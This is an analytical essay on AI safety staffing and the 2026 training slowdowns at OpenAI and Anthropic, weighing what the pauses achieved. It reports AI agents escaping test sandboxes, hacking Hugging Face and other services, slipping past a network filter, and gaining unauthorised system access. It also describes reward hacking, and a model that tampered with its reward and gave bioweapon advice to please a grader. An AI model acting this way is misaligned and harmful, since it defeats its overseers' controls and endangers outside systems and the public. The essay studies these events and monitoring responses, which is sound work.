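*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a broader count than Green-Lowe's, with 604 people at technical safety organisations and about 500 at non-technical ones. (A second copy of the analysis gives 620 technical staff and lists one organisation, Apart Research, twice.) In 2022 the estimates were about 300 and 100. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff therefore fell from about 3:1 to about 1.2:1, which weakens the argument that governance is neglected compared with technical work.

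The count depends heavily on how its author sorted organisations. The author found them with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list includes security and misuse as well as alignment, while the non-technical list includes regulators, research institutes and campaigners. The non-technical list also includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though one of the centre's staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant. Another reader said the technical list missed many academics and Chinese groups.

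The non-technical total also hides the shortage of advocates that concerns Green-Lowe. Only 79 of those people work at organisations labelled "advocacy", about one for every eight on the technical side. That figure is uncertain because the list omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group to which Coefficient Giving granted $3 million in 2024.

Which field looks more neglected can depend on how evaluation groups are classified. The analysis counts 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute as technical staff, and another 25 at the UK institute as governance staff. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities takes technical skill, but governments and companies can use the results to decide what to allow. Moving the 100 evaluators to the non-technical side would give it about 600 people and leave 504 on the technical side, so technical safety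 would look like the more neglected field.

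## The 2026 slowdowns at AI companies as a test of bought time

Larsen and colleagues had no real slowdown to study when they proposed in 2022 that alignment researchers should work on buying time, but there had been several by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or slowed parts of their work, mostly after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and both described what they did in the meantime. These slowdowns are a weak test of bought time because they were short and each company was reporting on itself.

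### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

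On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its new model, Astra, might reach the level of cybersecurity ability that its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, label Critical. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

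Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in which an outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) for several weeks.

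OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused because an agent slipped past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but it did not say for how long. It also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

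The longest delay with a stated length began in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

| 2026 | What slowed or stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month |
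| July and August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unknown |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

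None of these delays stopped all of a company's work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models while holding back parts of their training. A developer that halts a release can still use the model in its own research, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected the public without slowing OpenAI much.

### Company choice, company rules and accidents

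No government ordered any of these delays. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its plan to hold Astra back. The closest thing to a binding rule was OpenAI's own framework, which OpenAI can rewrite.

Anthropic had done that with its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The rewritten version, in force from 24 February, replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, so the old pledge was weaker than many readers had assumed.

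In mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have swapped roles. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some training and testing. It then chose a six-week delay in November, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. A company can therefore pause without having pledged to. But Anthropic did so in a year when its main rival was also stopping work, and nobody knows whether it would pause if a rival were about to overtake it.

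A donor choosing between advocacy and research has reason to care what caused the delays. Fortune described the summer pauses as partly a response to growing concern among AI company employees, more than 1,300 of whom had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI instead cites the Hugging Face attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI's explanation fits the dates better for the first pause, because the company says it stopped some work immediately after the attack, which it disclosed on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared. The letter may have made it easier to extend the pause or to announce it.

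If accidents were the main cause of the slowdowns, the record fits what Jeremie Harris and Malo Bourgon expected, that preparation is useful after a frightening event. That is a reason to fund plans and technical tools in advance. The record is weaker evidence of how much delay a campaign could win in a year without such an event.

### What people want the time for

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international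 coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

According to the letter quoted in Reece (2026), the time would be used to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Larsen and colleagues had wanted time mainly for alignment research. Addressing emerging risks can include that research, but companies and governments could work on security and oversight even if alignment research were stuck, so someone who thinks alignment is hopeless could sign the letter.

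Amodei was more specific in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided companies used the time to advance alignment. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how to use the technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he proposed for the time, including better day-to-day operations, interpretability research and more testing.

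Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says current models are a "gold mine of insight". Larsen and colleagues likewise think a late year of bought time is worth more than an early one.

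But Amodei's argument holds only for research that needs advanced models to experiment on. Soares thought the scarce work was conceptual, and a theorist could have used the three years after 2023 just as well as the next two. If Soares was right, Amodei has identified a good time for some alignment research but overlooked the part that takes longest.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he isn't persuaded by the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

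Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about how difficult alignment is, and so about how much a delay of a year or two is worth.

### How much time a six-week delay buys

Lifland's group also projected that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push dangerous AI capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly low.

The gap between six weeks and three days exists mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving training methods and designing experiments while the run is delayed, so the model may be better when it arrives. Other companies also keep working during the delay.

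About 600 people did technical safety work in 2025. If everyone developing advanced AI had stopped for six weeks, those 600 would have gained about 69 researcher-years. A delay of two and a half days gives them about four.

However, the dates on which AI becomes dangerous to the world are a poor measure of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei wrote that the company needed time to improve the alignment of this particular model and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could copy (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If six weeks is enough to finish that work, the delay has succeeded even if superintelligence arrives on nearly the same day. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it will be enough, because the training run is due to start in January.

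Slowdowns free people as well as time. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped building most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning. If each of the 150 spent two months on this work, they did 25 person-years of it, several times what the six-week delay gains on Lifland's estimate. That labour went mainly to security, though, and product engineers would be less useful in alignment research.

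Waiting periods look more promising. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this while AI progress sped up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates of the delays under that law are about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. So even the law would fall well short of Amodei's extra year or two, unless a regulator lengthened the waiting period substantially, as his proposal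 allows.

### Why the companies don't stop for longer

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slowed by two years alone would lose its lead over its American rivals within months. If all the American companies slowed together, a two-year delay would still be two to four times their lead over China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies agreed progress might soon require a slowdown, but that none could risk slowing down alone.

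That makes government involvement hard to avoid, and the response to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which might help them in an emergency but doesn't limit training.

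On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These checks could help outsiders verify an agreed slowdown, but they don't require one.

Amodei had proposed a stronger check, in which outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, a rival or regulator would have to rely largely on a company's word that it was pacing itself.

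By November Amodei was asking for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and govern the pace of development. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI, in its statement the same day, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

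A rule of that kind would give companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment research, because they would earn the right to continue by making their models easier to monitor. But a regulator would need reliable ways to judge the safeguards. Although Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, he thinks current risk assessment cannot avoid disputed judgement calls. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which regulators could measure without deciding how safe a model is. If he is right, a compute cap could begin sooner than a safeguards rule, which needs progress in alignment science before it can work well.

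### What the pauses produced

The clearest gains were in security. During its August slowdown, OpenAI isolated risky programs more strictly, restricted their internet access, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Automatic detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being watched. A company can get engineering results like these in weeks, and OpenAI links them directly to the slowdown.

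Its alignment results are harder to trace. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, against 59 percent for Sol.

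These are large improvements, but OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running lines of work, including changes to pretraining and more consistent grading during reinforcement learning. It does not compare Astra before and after the two-week pause, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the pause. In late September, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, an area in which Astra had done very well.

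The pause also held up some safety research. OpenAI said in August that many tasks remained on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. That order was sensible, but it means that some of this work had stopped too. Anthropic also suspended cybersecurity evaluations, which are partly meant to reveal dangerous behaviour. The multiplier argument doesn't account for these interruptions, because it assumes that every alignment researcher can keep working through a delay.

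Anthropic's best evidence comes from an earlier, less visible delay. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after fixing them.

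To see what such flaws do, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

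The experiment is good evidence that cheating during training can make a model dangerous, and it gives fair reason to think that cleaning up the environments helped. But all 80 environments were flawed, whereas a normal training run mixes a minority of flawed tasks with many sound ones, so the experiment can't measure how much the April freeze achieved. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened.

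Human error contributed to those gaps. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests that target the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

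All of this work addressed known faults, and many engineers could do it at once. The pauses were too short to test whether a longer one would help with Soares's serial work, because a theorist would hardly have started in six weeks.

### Can automated researchers make up for lost time?

AI systems that do alignment research themselves might make bought time much more valuable, or much less necessary. Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had ten target failures, each a specific kind of bad behaviour to correct. For comparison, 28 human researchers covered seven of them. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison between AI systems and people. One reason for caution is that averages over ten failures and over seven can differ just because the other three were easier or harder. A fair comparison would also require both sides to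 have the same time, computing power and prior knowledge of each problem.

If automated researchers are reliable and cheap, they could end the shortage of labour that made alignment look like the bottleneck in 2022. A company could set hundreds of them to work on each failure as it appeared, so the number of trained people would matter much less. Donors might then do more good by paying for computing power, or by making sure every developer used the results.

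The less hopeful reading is that correcting a known failure is work that can run in parallel. In Soares's model, automated researchers could finish all 900 person-years of separable work and leave the four long pieces untouched. Someone also had to choose the ten failures. In the summer incidents, Anthropic's tests had not revealed the problem, so no one could have assigned it to an automated researcher beforehand.

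Anthropic's trouble with its training environments suggests that the next shortage might be of human judgement. Automated monitors raised warnings faster than people could judge them. To use invented numbers, correcting a failure might take eight weeks of experiments, plus two weeks for people to decide what counts as a failure and whether the correction worked. Automating the experiments completely would cut the job from ten weeks to two. Adding a thousand more automated researchers would not shorten it further, but a trustworthy way to automate the judgement would.

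The same systems can also speed up capabilities research, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the old pace, and automation makes capabilities research five times faster, so it arrives in two years. If alignment research also goes five times faster, researchers still get ten years' worth of work done. If it goes only twice as fast, they get four, and governments would have to add three years of delay to restore the original ten. Faster alignment research could therefore strengthen the case for delay if capabilities research sped up even more.

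A waiting period might help alignment catch up. Amodei's proposed law would stop a company from using a new model to make future models more capable, but his wording would still let the company use the model on alignment. If the model did alignment research at five times the human pace, a 14-day wait would allow ten weeks' worth of work before it could help build its successor. Whether that work would include anything besides known failures depends on the same unanswered question about judgement.
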